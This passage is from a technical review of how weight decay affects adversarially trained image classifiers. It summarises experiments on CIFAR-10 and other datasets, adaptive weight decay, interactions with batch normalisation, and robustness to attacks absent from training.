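With weak decay, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but robust accuracy on held-out images stopped rising and then dropped. The reversal was clearer in the loss on attacked held-out images. With strong decay, the reversal disappeared, but the network could no longer fit the training images well, and its final robustness was lower. The best of the 17 strengths tested, 0.00089, lay in between, but the network still overfitted somewhat.

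No constant weight decay strength removed robust overfitting without causing underfitting. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the classification loss and the weight penalty. Training has difficulty shrinking the weights when the classification loss dominates and fitting the images when the penalty dominates.

### The CIFAR-10 sweeps

Pang and colleagues trained two wide residual networks with the three weight decay strengths they had found in the literature. Each run lasted 110 epochs, and they kept the version with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD. The figures are percentages of test images.

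| Network | Decay | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On both networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly six points higher with the strongest decay than with the weakest. Clean accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less on the first network and by 0.8 on the second, so someone tuning the decay on clean accuracy alone would have had almost no reason to prefer one strength over another.

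Overfitting explains part of this result. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy began to fall earlier. When Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before the networks began to overfit, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ still gave the best robustness. They also plotted slices of the decision boundary around test images and found wider margins with the stronger decay. Weight decay therefore seems to improve the network even before early stopping would end the run.

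The pattern held for other kinds of adversarial training, though the gains varied. In TRADES, raising the decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy by two to three points on WRN-34-10 and by 3.8 points in one WRN-34-20 setting. The same change added only 1.1 points in FastAT, which uses single-step attacks, and 1.4 in FreeAT, which saves time by reusing gradient computations. Those two ran for only 15 and 24 epochs, so the networks may have had less time to overfit. Clean accuracy rose by about 0.7 points with both methods.

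Gowal and colleagues tested a wider range of weight decay values, including zero, on WRN-28-10. They measured robustness with two of AutoAttack's PGD variants and another strong attack, a combination that gave almost the same results as AutoAttack on published networks.

| Decay | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69 | 45.74 | 88.82 | 53.58 |
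| 5×10⁻⁵ | 84.95 | 49.34 | 90.98 | 56.31 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.04 | 50.72 | 89.99 | 57.40 |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 1×10⁻³ | 85.16 | 50.44 | 90.61 | 58.41 |
| 5×10⁻³ | 79.47 | 47.61 | 86.60 | 55.10 |

A weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ worked best without the extra images and tied for best with them. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points without the extra images and by 4.83 points with them, so the penalty still helped when the training set was much larger.

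Removing the penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points without the extra images, and making it ten times stronger lowered it by 5.4. Clean accuracy is therefore insensitive to weight decay only in the middle of the range. Neither sweep shows any sign of a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, since the settings that badly hurt one also hurt the other.

The two studies disagree about how much robust accuracy improves between weight decays of 1×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues gained 5.8 points on WRN-34-10, whereas Gowal and colleagues gained 0.08. The smaller gain is well within noise, since the robust accuracy of ten networks trained at 5×10⁻⁴ varied by ±0.23 points. The studies used networks of different depths, lowered the learning rate at different times and chose their final weights differently. Gowal and colleagues also trained two networks at each setting and kept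 the one that did better on held-out images. Neither study tested which of these differences matters, so it is unclear how much careful tuning helps. The harm from using no weight decay is clearer, although only one of the two studies measured it.

A third study shows why such tuning complicates comparisons between methods. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced DS-Net, a network that combines several types of building block and learns how to weight them. At a decay of 5×10⁻⁴, its smaller version had 85.39% clean accuracy and 54.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A WRN-34-10 that they trained with the same decay had 86.32% and 51.95%. The new architecture's 2.2-point advantage under PGD is less than a third of what Pang and colleagues gained by changing the decay. Under AutoAttack, which Du and colleagues ran on an eighth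 of the test images, the two networks were nearly equal, with DS-Net at 49.98% and the WRN at 50.01%.

Pang and colleagues recommended a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-10, and Dai and colleagues still used that value in 2025. But it doesn't suit every network or dataset. Pang and colleagues found that it badly harmed networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh and ELU, for which they used 5×10⁻⁵ instead. Ghiasi and colleagues found optimal strengths ranging from 5×10⁻⁷ on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, to 5×10⁻³ on a small dataset of flowers.

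### Adaptive weight decay

Constant decay uses the same λ throughout training, although the gradient of the classification loss changes a great deal. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive weight decay (AWD), which changes λ at every step to keep the two influences on the weights in proportion. Each step works as follows:

1. Attack the current batch of training images, and compute the gradient ∇L of the classification loss with respect to the weights w.
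2. Set λₜ = λ_awd · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖, where λ_awd is a constant chosen in advance.
3. Smooth the result by taking λ̄ = 0.1 × (previous λ̄) + 0.9 × λₜ.
4. Update the weights with new w = w − α(∇L + λ̄w), where α is the learning rate.

Suppose λ_awd is 0.022, the weights have a norm of 10 and the gradient has a norm of 0.5. Then λₜ is 0.0011, and the decay term λₜw has a norm of 0.011, or 2.2% of the gradient's. If the gradient's norm grows to 2, λₜ rises to 0.0044 and the decay term stays at 2.2% of the gradient's norm. With a constant λ of 0.0011, the decay term's norm would stay at 0.011, which is only about 0.6% of the larger gradient's. The smoothing delays the adjustment only slightly. If λ̄ was 0.0011 before the gradient grew, it becomes 0.0041 one step later. The method adds almost no computing time because training already computes the gradient, and the algorithm treats λ̄ as a fixed number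 when it updates the weights.

Decay is meant to be strongest when the gradient of the classification loss is largest. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that this stops the network from settling early into a solution that overfits the training images. When the gradient is small, the decay weakens too, so it does not keep shrinking the weights at the expense of the fit.

They compared AWD with the best constant decay on six image datasets, trying up to twice as many strengths for constant decay as for AWD. The accuracies below are percentages of test images, and the test attack is AutoAttack. The last column gives the norm of all the network's weights. Each cell shows constant decay first and AWD second.

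| Dataset | Clean | Robust | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 → 87.08 | 45.19 → 50.03 | 35.6 → 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 → 61.39 | 22.53 → 27.15 | 51.3 → 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87 → 48.46 | 16.73 → 19.74 | 25.6 → 15.0 |
| SVHN | 92.04 → 93.04 | 44.16 → 47.10 | 102.1 → 5.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 83.96 → 85.42 | 78.73 → 79.24 | 14.4 → 9.1 |
| Flowers | 90.98 → 90.39 | 32.35 → 39.22 | 19.9 → 13.9 |

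Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, and clean accuracy rose on five. On CIFAR-10 the advantage also held at other attack budgets, with each model trained and tested at the same budget. The advantage was only half a point at 2/255, where the constant version already reached 82.5%, and 3.7 points at 16/255.

The CIFAR-10 gain partly reflects a weak baseline. Gowal and colleagues had reached 50.44% on the same architecture with a constant decay of 1×10⁻³, close to the strength that gave Ghiasi and colleagues 45.19%. One important difference is that Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, while Gowal and colleagues cut it sharply twice. When Gowal and colleagues tried a cosine curve, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. Ghiasi and colleagues also used a slightly weaker training attack and held back more of the training images. AWD recovers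 most of the accuracy lost to this less favourable set-up, but these results don't show that it beats a well-tuned constant decay.

Results for different training lengths support the same conclusion. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, using the best constant weight decay strength found in a separate search at each length.

| Epochs | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant decay | 48.0 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
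| AWD | 49.5 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 48.8 |

AWD's advantage over constant weight decay was only 1.5 points after 50 epochs but more than four after 100 or more, mainly because the constant-decay networks lost accuracy with further training. Networks trained with AWD overfitted less, but their accuracy still fell between 100 and 300 epochs.

AWD has little to correct when the network does not overfit. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, Ghiasi and colleagues compared four strengths of AWD with four of constant weight decay. The best robust accuracy was 26.84% with AWD and 26.71% with constant decay, a smaller difference than most of the gaps between neighbouring strengths. They also acknowledge that λ_awd still needs tuning for each dataset and architecture.

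AWD did better when combined with ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes to the weights. On CIFAR-100, the two together reached 29.54% robust accuracy. ASAM with a constant decay of 5×10⁻⁴ reached 22.55%, but searching again for the best constant strength raised that to 26.38%. Retuning ordinary weight decay therefore achieved more than half of AWD's apparent gain over the 5×10⁻⁴ setting.

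### Weight norms and batch normalisation

The AWD networks were more robust and had smaller weights, but the measurements don't support a simple causal link between the two. On SVHN the weight norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while on Flowers the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

Xiao and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones by multiplying the norms of all the layers and dividing by the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training, and they report that larger weight norms accompanied a larger robust generalisation gap. These results agree with their bound, but a correlation cannot show that shrinking the weights would close the gap. The ratio could also be larger because adversarially trained networks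 have smaller margins, even if their weights were no larger.

Batch normalisation makes weight norms even harder to interpret. Most modern image classifiers, including wide residual networks, use it between layers. For each unit, it subtracts the unit's average output over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

The size of the weights feeding into batch normalisation has no effect on its output, except through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2, and two images give it inputs of 1 and 3. Its outputs are 2 and 6, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so batch normalisation turns them into −1 and +1. Halving the weight changes the outputs to 1 and 3, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the normalised values are still −1 and +1.

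A network can therefore compute exactly the same function with much smaller weights. The product of the layers' norms then no longer bounds how far an attack can move the logits, unless the bound also accounts for dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks with the weights.

The ratio used by Xiao and colleagues has a similar problem. In a simple ReLU network without bias terms, halving one layer's weights also halves the margin, so the ratio does not change. If batch normalisation follows that layer, halving the weights leaves the margin unchanged, so the ratio halves even though the network computes the same function. Their bound covers networks without batch normalisation.

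On CIFAR-10, the AWD network fitted the training images almost as closely as the network trained with constant weight decay, although its weight norm was only a fifth as large (7.11 against 35.58). Ghiasi and colleagues computed the constant-decay objective, which is classification loss plus weight penalty, for both networks. It was 0.08 for the AWD network and 0.58 for the constant-decay network. With λ = 0.00089, the penalty accounts for about 0.02 of the first figure and 0.56 of the second, which leaves classification losses of about 0.06 and 0.02.

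Weight decay still affects networks with batch normalisation in at least two ways. The final layer usually has no batch normalisation after it, so smaller weights there shrink the logits. Some training set-ups also apply decay to batch normalisation's learned scales, which affect the network's output.

In the normalised layers, smaller weights make each training step larger relative to the weights. Suppose a layer's weights have a norm of 10, the gradient has a norm of 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. A plain gradient step changes the weights by 0.01, or 0.1% of their norm. If the weights shrink to a norm of 5 without changing the function, the same absolute change in the weights has twice the effect on the output, so the gradient doubles to 0.2. The step becomes 0.02, or 0.4% of the norm. Halving the weights therefore has the same effect on these layers as multiplying the learning rate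 by four.

Weight decay may therefore act partly by changing how fast the network learns rather than by penalizing complexity, in which case the best decay would depend on the learning rate. Ghiasi and colleagues saw a strong dependence of this kind when training on CIFAR-100 without attacks. At a learning rate of 0.1, constant decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and AWD reached almost the same clean accuracy, 80.5% and 80.7%. At a learning rate of 1.0, AWD reached 77.6% and constant decay only 7.9%.

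## Does weight decay protect against attacks absent from training?

Weight decay does not depend on a choice of attack, so it might protect a network against attacks absent from training. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made the most direct case for this in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, arguing that adversarial training makes a model robust to some changes but tends to make it more vulnerable to others, whereas weight decay reduces errors of every kind. Their evidence comes from a linear classifier of handwritten digits and a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

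### Scaling and shifting the loss

Their argument starts with a linear classifier whose output is w·x + b. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let d(x) be the ℓ2 distance from the image x to the decision boundary, with a minus sign on the negative side. The output is this distance multiplied by the norm of the weights:

w·x + b = ‖w‖₂ d(x)

The logistic loss on the image is therefore

log(1 + e^(−‖w‖₂ · y d(x)))

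Here y d(x) is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes only the multiplier ‖w‖₂, not the distances, so in this sense weight decay rescales the loss.

An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of ε moves the image straight towards the boundary, to x − εy w/‖w‖₂. That lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₂, and the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−‖w‖₂ · (y d(x) − ε)))

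Adversarial training subtracts ε from each training image's distance to the decision boundary and leaves the multiplier unchanged. The model is therefore trained as if every image were closer to the boundary than it is, or already on the wrong side.

The two changes shift influence over training to different images. An image's influence depends on the slope of the loss at the model's output, which is near 0 when the answer is confident and correct, and near 1 when it is confident and wrong. The table gives this slope for three images, with large weights, with small weights, and with large weights and an attack.

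| y d(x) | ‖w‖₂ = 10 | ‖w‖₂ = 1 | ‖w‖₂ = 10, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

With large weights, the classifier learns almost entirely from images that are near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. With small weights, all three images matter about equally. If the weights are small enough, w points roughly from the average image of one class to the average image of the other, so a few odd training images can't easily distort the classifier. The attack in the last column makes the second image count as a mistake, although the classifier gets it right without the attack.

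Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is safer than adversarial training. Too much weight decay makes the classifier underfit, but the images stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. Adversarial training with a large perturbation size ε moves most images to the wrong side, and training can then become unstable. In their digit experiments, adversarial training failed at ε = 0.5.

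### Why ℓ∞ training contains an ℓ1 norm

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ε can lower the correct output by ε‖w‖₁, as in the earlier example with w = (3, 4). The loss under attack is therefore

log(1 + e^(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁]))

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty would instead be added outside the logarithm:

log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁

Both expressions discourage a large ℓ1 norm. Outside the logarithm, the penalty has the same strength λ for every image. Inside it, the strength is ε times the slope of the loss, which varies from image to image. With ε = 0.25, the slopes of 0.0003 and 0.88 in the table give strengths of about 0.00008 and 0.22.

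Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced this form of adversarial training, described it as an advantage that the penalty could fade once the classifier became confident. Galloway and colleagues reply that the penalty fades only for confident correct answers, and that a classifier can reach these only if ε is small. With a medium ε, their digit classifier spent most of its training where the slope is close to 1 and the penalty is nearly at full strength.

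### Threes and sevens

They tested these ideas by training logistic regression to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 in MNIST. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. No ℓ∞ attack with the same budget is stronger against a linear classifier. The budget ε was 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The figures are percentages of test images, and some are approximate.

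| Training | Clean error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (earlier baseline) | 1.6 | 99 |
| None, weights set from class averages | 5.2 | 60 |
| Class averages, then ℓ2 decay | 4 | 59 |
| Random start, strong ℓ2 decay | 4 | 64 |
| Random start, strong ℓ1 decay | 4 | 43 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 4 | 29 |

The paper's headline result is a fall in error from 99% to 59%, with a 2.4-point drop in clean accuracy. But Galloway and colleagues initialized the 59% classifier's weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which alone brought the error down to 60%. They note that training with ℓ2 decay ends up near the same weights, as the scaling argument would suggest. The fairer figure for weight decay is the 64% error it reached from random weights, which is still a large improvement on 99%.

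None of the classifiers trained with weight decay in the table matched the adversarially trained one under FGSM. The evidence for decay comes from an ℓ0 attack, which sets a few pixels to full brightness and which none of the classifiers had trained on. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels was enough to reduce the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance. The ordinary classifier withstood this attack but not FGSM, and the classifier with ℓ2 decay did reasonably well against both.

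Galloway and colleagues chose those pixels by looking for the largest and smallest weights in classifiers tuned for ℓ∞ robustness, so the test may have been harder on such classifiers than on the others. One of the two classifiers they used to choose the pixels was trained with strong ℓ1 decay and no adversarial training. An ℓ1 penalty tends to concentrate the weights on a few pixels, which helps against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly but hurts against one who changes a few pixels a lot.

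In the same experiment, FGSM training at ε = 0.25 always converged to the same solution, with or without ℓ2 decay of strength 0.05. Decay therefore had no lasting effect on this adversarially trained classifier and could not have protected it against the pixel attack.

### A small network with decay against a large one

On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues compared two networks trained with PGD at 8/255. One was the wide residual network published by Mądry and colleagues. The other had four layers and 0.4% as many weights, and Galloway's group trained it with ℓ2 decay at a strength of 0.001.

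The first unseen attack swaps pixel values at random, separately in each colour channel. With 26% of the values swapped, the small network classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the large PGD-trained network and 15.4% for an ordinary network of the larger design. With fewer than about 11% of the values swapped, the large PGD-trained network was more accurate than the small one.

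Random swapping is a weak attack because it doesn't search for the most damaging swap. The second unseen attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), searches for effective changes by estimating which pixels matter most for a chosen wrong class. It then sets a pair of those pixels to full strength and repeats both steps until it succeeds or reaches its limit. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower figures indicate a more robust network.

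| Source images | Pixel values changed, at most | Large network | Small network with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 33 | 20 |
| 10 | 2% | 58 | 52 |
| 10 | 3% | 81 | 69 |
| 10 | 4% | 86 | 81 |
| 10 | 5% | 89 | 88 |
| 100 | 1% | 28.4 | 26.9 |

The small network did better in every row, but most rows use only ten images, each attacked once for each of the nine wrong classes. When Galloway and colleagues used 100 images, the small network's advantage at a 1% limit shrank from 13 percentage points to 1.5, or about 14 of 900 attempts. That difference is too small to show that either network resists the attack better.

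The large network was also clearly better under ℓ∞ attacks of ordinary size. The small network did better only when perturbations exceeded about 40/255, five times the limit used in training.

### How much of this comes from weight decay?

The two networks differ in much more than weight decay. The small one has an eighth as many layers, no batch normalisation and no bias terms. Galloway and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing target for each class with a softer one, and began adversarial training after the first 50 of 250 epochs. Its first layer uses 8×8-pixel filters, which average over many pixels and may by themselves reduce the effect of scattered noise.

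A fairer test compares the small network with an identical one trained without decay. Under PGD, decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for budgets below 16/255, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without decay did better, though accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. Budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 count as unforeseen in the strict sense of Dai and colleagues. So decay helped against some unseen attacks here, but only larger versions of the training attack.

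Galloway and colleagues report that weight decay helped against pixel swapping at every level, but they show the size of the benefit only in a graph. They say the benefit was largest when fewer than 20% or between 40% and 90% of the values were swapped. The 26% in the headline comparison is outside both ranges, so most of the 31-point gap at that level could come from the other differences between the networks. The paper gives no like-for-like figures for JSMA.

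One small comparison does not fit the scaling argument. If a four-layer network has no biases or batch normalisation, halving every weight divides its logits by 16, so weight decay should make its predictions less confident. Galloway and colleagues made "fooling images" by starting from noise and changing it until the network classified it as a chosen class. The network's confidence in these images ranged from 32% to 63% without decay and from 41% to 81% with it. This is weak evidence, with only one image per class, but it suggests that decay does more to a trained network than shrink its outputs.

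### Matching the weight norm to the attack

The digit experiment suggested that ℓ1 and ℓ2 decay protect against different attacks, and there is a theoretical reason for this. Suppose two linear classifiers take the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, and both have weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1. One spreads its weights equally over all the values, and the other puts all its weight on a single value. The table shows the most that each attacker can change each classifier's output.

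| Attack | Equal weights | One weight |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One value changed by 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both classifiers. An ℓ1 penalty is smaller for the classifier with a single weight, which is much safer against the ℓ∞ attack but much worse against the attack on one value. A penalty on the largest weight is smaller for the other classifier. For each attack, the dual norm of the weights gives the furthest the classifier's output can move per unit of budget. The dual norms for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ respectively.

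Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out what this means for learning from limited data. They consider linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most W. Under an ℓ∞ attack, they prove that the Rademacher complexity, which bounds the gap between training and test performance, is at most

ordinary complexity + εW d^(1/q) / √n

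where d is the number of input values, n the number of training images, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no smaller bound is possible. If the limit is on the ℓ2 norm, then q = 2 and the second term grows with √d. If it is on the ℓ1 norm, q is infinite, d^(1/q) is 1, and the number of pixels has no direct effect on that term. They also prove that the √d term appears for neural networks when the limit is on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how far each layer can stretch its input.

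In experiments on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that a stronger ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap between robust performance on training and test images, both for linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images and for a four-layer network. The gap grew with the number of pixels when they compared 196-, 784- and 3,136-pixel versions of the images, keeping each image's ℓ2 norm the same. A narrower gap does not guarantee higher robust accuracy, because a strong penalty can close it by making training performance worse. The experiments used the same attack for training and testing, so the results don't show whether the penalty protects against other attacks.

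Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the linear result to other attacks. As Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) report in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, limiting the ℓr norm of the weights multiplies the attack's contribution by

max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1)

where p* is the dual of the attack norm. With 3,072 input values, the factors are as follows.

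| Limit on the weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 3,072 | 55 | 1 |

The bound also contains W, the size of the limit, which depends on the norm. The table leaves W out, which is why the ℓ1 norm looks best there against every attack. If a good classifier has to use all 3,072 values about equally, its ℓ1 norm is 55 times its ℓ2 norm. The limit on the ℓ1 norm must then be 55 times as large, which cancels the ℓ1 norm's advantage against ℓ∞ attacks and makes its guarantee against ℓ2 attacks worse than the ℓ2 norm's.

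Tsilivis and colleagues find that the better penalty against an ℓ∞ attack also depends on the data. They compare the guarantees for ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties in four cases, assuming that a robust linear classifier exists.

| Labels depend on | Non-zero values per image | Better without attack | Better under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| few values | few | similar | ℓ1 |
| few values | many | ℓ1 | ℓ1 |
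| many values | few | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| many values | many | similar | similar |

In the first row, suppose that four of the 3,072 values determine the label and each image has four non-zero values. The attack then adds a term to the bound proportional to 4ε with the ℓ1 penalty and to √(4 × 3,072) ε, or about 111ε, with the ℓ2 penalty. Without an attack, the two guarantees are nearly the same, so a penalty that is harmless in ordinary training can be a poor choice in adversarial training. In the third row, the ℓ2 penalty gives the better guarantee even though ℓ1 is the dual norm.

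These results concern one attack at a time, so they do not measure how protection against one attack carries over to another. But they suggest that no single weight norm can be best for all attacks. Ordinary weight decay uses the ℓ2 norm, which should work better against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks unless the data resemble the last two rows.

### The norm that training already favours

Training can also keep the weights small without any penalty. When several classifiers fit the training data perfectly, the optimiser tends to find one with a small norm, a tendency known as implicit bias. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse it for linear classifiers trained on attacked images that a linear boundary can separate. They prove that gradient descent, with very small steps and unlimited time, approaches the direction with the smallest ℓ2 norm that still classifies every attacked training image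 correctly. For some positive λ that grows with the attack budget, this is the same as minimising

‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖_p*

subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training image. For an ℓ∞ attack, the second norm is ℓ1.

Every correct output must be at least 1, so training cannot lower these norms just by rescaling the classifier. A smaller ‖w‖₂ therefore guarantees a larger ℓ2 distance from the boundary, and a smaller ‖w‖₁ guarantees a larger ℓ∞ distance. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect an ℓ2 penalty to help an ℓ∞-trained classifier against ℓ2 attacks. But in this setting gradient descent supplies the ℓ2 term by itself, so weight decay might add little.

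There is some evidence that an explicit penalty still improves robustness. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser et al., 2021) proves that a positive ridge (ℓ2) penalty on the weights improves robust performance in linear regression and in adversarially trained logistic regression. These results apply to models with many more input variables than training examples, where the inputs are random Gaussian and all equally variable. The benefit appears even when every training label is correct, so it does not come from ignoring bad labels. Ordinary linear regression does not train on attacks, so that result is relevant to unseen attacks, though only for this simple kind of data.

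*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cites Hao and Zhang, who found cases in which the smallest-norm perfect fit predicts ordinary data increasingly well while its error under attack grows without limit. The paper also points out that such results do not rule out other perfect fits that are more robust.

In networks with more than one layer, weight decay may not act as an ℓ2 penalty on the function the network computes. Tsilivis and colleagues show this with a "diagonal" network, a linear classifier that builds each of its weights from two others as w = u² − v². To make w = 4 with the smallest sum of squares, the network uses u = 2 and v = 0, which gives a sum of 4. To make w = −9, it uses u = 0 and v = 3, which gives a sum of 9. The smallest total for a classifier with these two weights is therefore 4 + 9 = 13, which is the classifier's ℓ1 norm. Weight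 decay on u and v thus acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the classifier, but it would act as an ℓ2 penalty if the classifier learned w directly.

Their simulations confirm that these differences can matter. When the labels and images both depended on many values, ordinary gradient descent generalised about as well without an attack as two methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training with few training examples, gradient descent did more than 20 points worse than those methods. The bounds had predicted only a small difference in that case, so they are imprecise even for linear classifiers.

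Tsilivis and colleagues found a smaller effect in a network with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish 2s from 7s in MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, reached robust accuracy 4.11 points higher on average than gradient descent, although both fitted all the attacked training images. Nobody has an equivalent formula for the deep networks used on CIFAR-10, so the theory cannot predict which norm weight decay favours in them, or which unseen attacks weight decay should help against.

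### Attacks that depend on how the weights are arranged

The ℓp norm of a classifier's weights does not depend on their order. For example, two linear classifiers of a row of four pixels, with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), have the same ℓp norm for every p. If an attacker moves a bright spot from the first pixel to the second, the first classifier's output stays at 1, while the second's drops from 1 to −1. A warping attack such as StAdv exploits differences between neighbouring weights, which a weight norm does not measure. Galloway and colleagues observed that weight decay gave their small network smoother first-layer filters, which could help against warping attacks, but they did not test any.

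The order of the weights also matters for attacks that add a wave to the image. Adding the pattern (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) to the row changes the second classifier's output by 4ε and leaves the first's unchanged. The single Fourier attack adds one such wave to the whole image at a chosen frequency, and it works on many convolutional networks without any knowledge of their weights. In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) compared weight decay with penalties designed for this attack.

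Absum penalises the absolute value of the sum of the weights in each convolutional filter. Kanai and colleagues reason that most filters receive their input from ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. These inputs can't match the sign of a negative weight, so they measure a filter's response to an input of all ones instead. For a filter with weights (2, −1, −1), the Absum penalty is 0, while the ℓ1 norm is 4. Weight decay and ℓ1 penalties reach zero only if every weight is zero, so strong penalties of either kind stop the network from fitting the data. Absum restricts the network much less because positive and negative weights can cancel.

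The reasoning is incomplete, because an attack can lower a ReLU output, though not below zero. A filter with weights (1, −1) also has a sum of zero but responds strongly to an alternating pattern. The measurements are therefore more informative than the derivation. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, as percentages of test images. The method in the last row limits each layer's spectral norm directly and took about ten times as long to compute as Absum.

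| Penalty | Clean | Average frequency | Worst frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 94.73 | 69.09 | 11.44 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 93.41 | 66.44 | 15.64 |
| Absum | 89.69 | 79.05 | 53.90 |
| Spectral norm limit | 88.37 | 85.57 | 73.99 |

Weight decay did far worse than Absum under the most damaging frequency, though its clean accuracy was five points higher. Kanai and colleagues tuned each penalty's strength for the best average performance under the Fourier attack, so these results are close to the best weight decay could give in their set-up. They report no results for a network without a penalty, so the comparison does not show whether weight decay helped at all.

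Two other tests do include a network without a penalty. In the first, Kanai and colleagues used PGD to attack one network, then tested a second network on the altered images. The second network was trained the same way from a different random start. In the second test, they removed high-frequency detail from each image. Each cell gives accuracy without a penalty, then with weight decay.

| Dataset | Transferred PGD | High frequencies removed |
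|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.87 → 48.94 | 99.01 → 98.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 19.74 → 3.46 | 84.03 → 83.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.85 → 18.48 | 47.46 → 52.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.68 → 17.40 | 31.80 → 36.15 |
| SVHN | 54.39 → 40.49 | 11.13 → 28.11 |

Weight decay lowered accuracy under transferred PGD by at least 14 points on three of the five datasets. When the images lost their fine detail, it raised accuracy on three datasets and made almost no difference on the other two. On SVHN, accuracy fell 14 points under transferred PGD but rose 17 points on the images without fine detail. These results contradict the claim that weight decay reduces errors of every kind.

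The transfer test attacked each network with images made for another network trained with the same penalty. Decay may make separately trained networks more alike, so that an attack on one works better on another. That would be a weakness if the attacker could train a similar network, but it does not mean that the same altered images would do more damage to a network with decay than to one without it.

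Kanai and colleagues also added the penalties to adversarial training. They trained with PGD at 8/255 and tested with PGD at several budgets. The three largest budgets are unforeseen in the strict sense.

| Network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 68.46 | 48.77 | 29.20 | 14.50 | 6.08 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay | 69.48 | 49.38 | 29.37 | 14.45 | 6.06 |
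| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 40.70 | 26.24 | 14.85 | 7.94 | 3.86 |
| CIFAR-100, weight decay | 41.14 | 27.05 | 15.90 | 8.26 | 4.28 |

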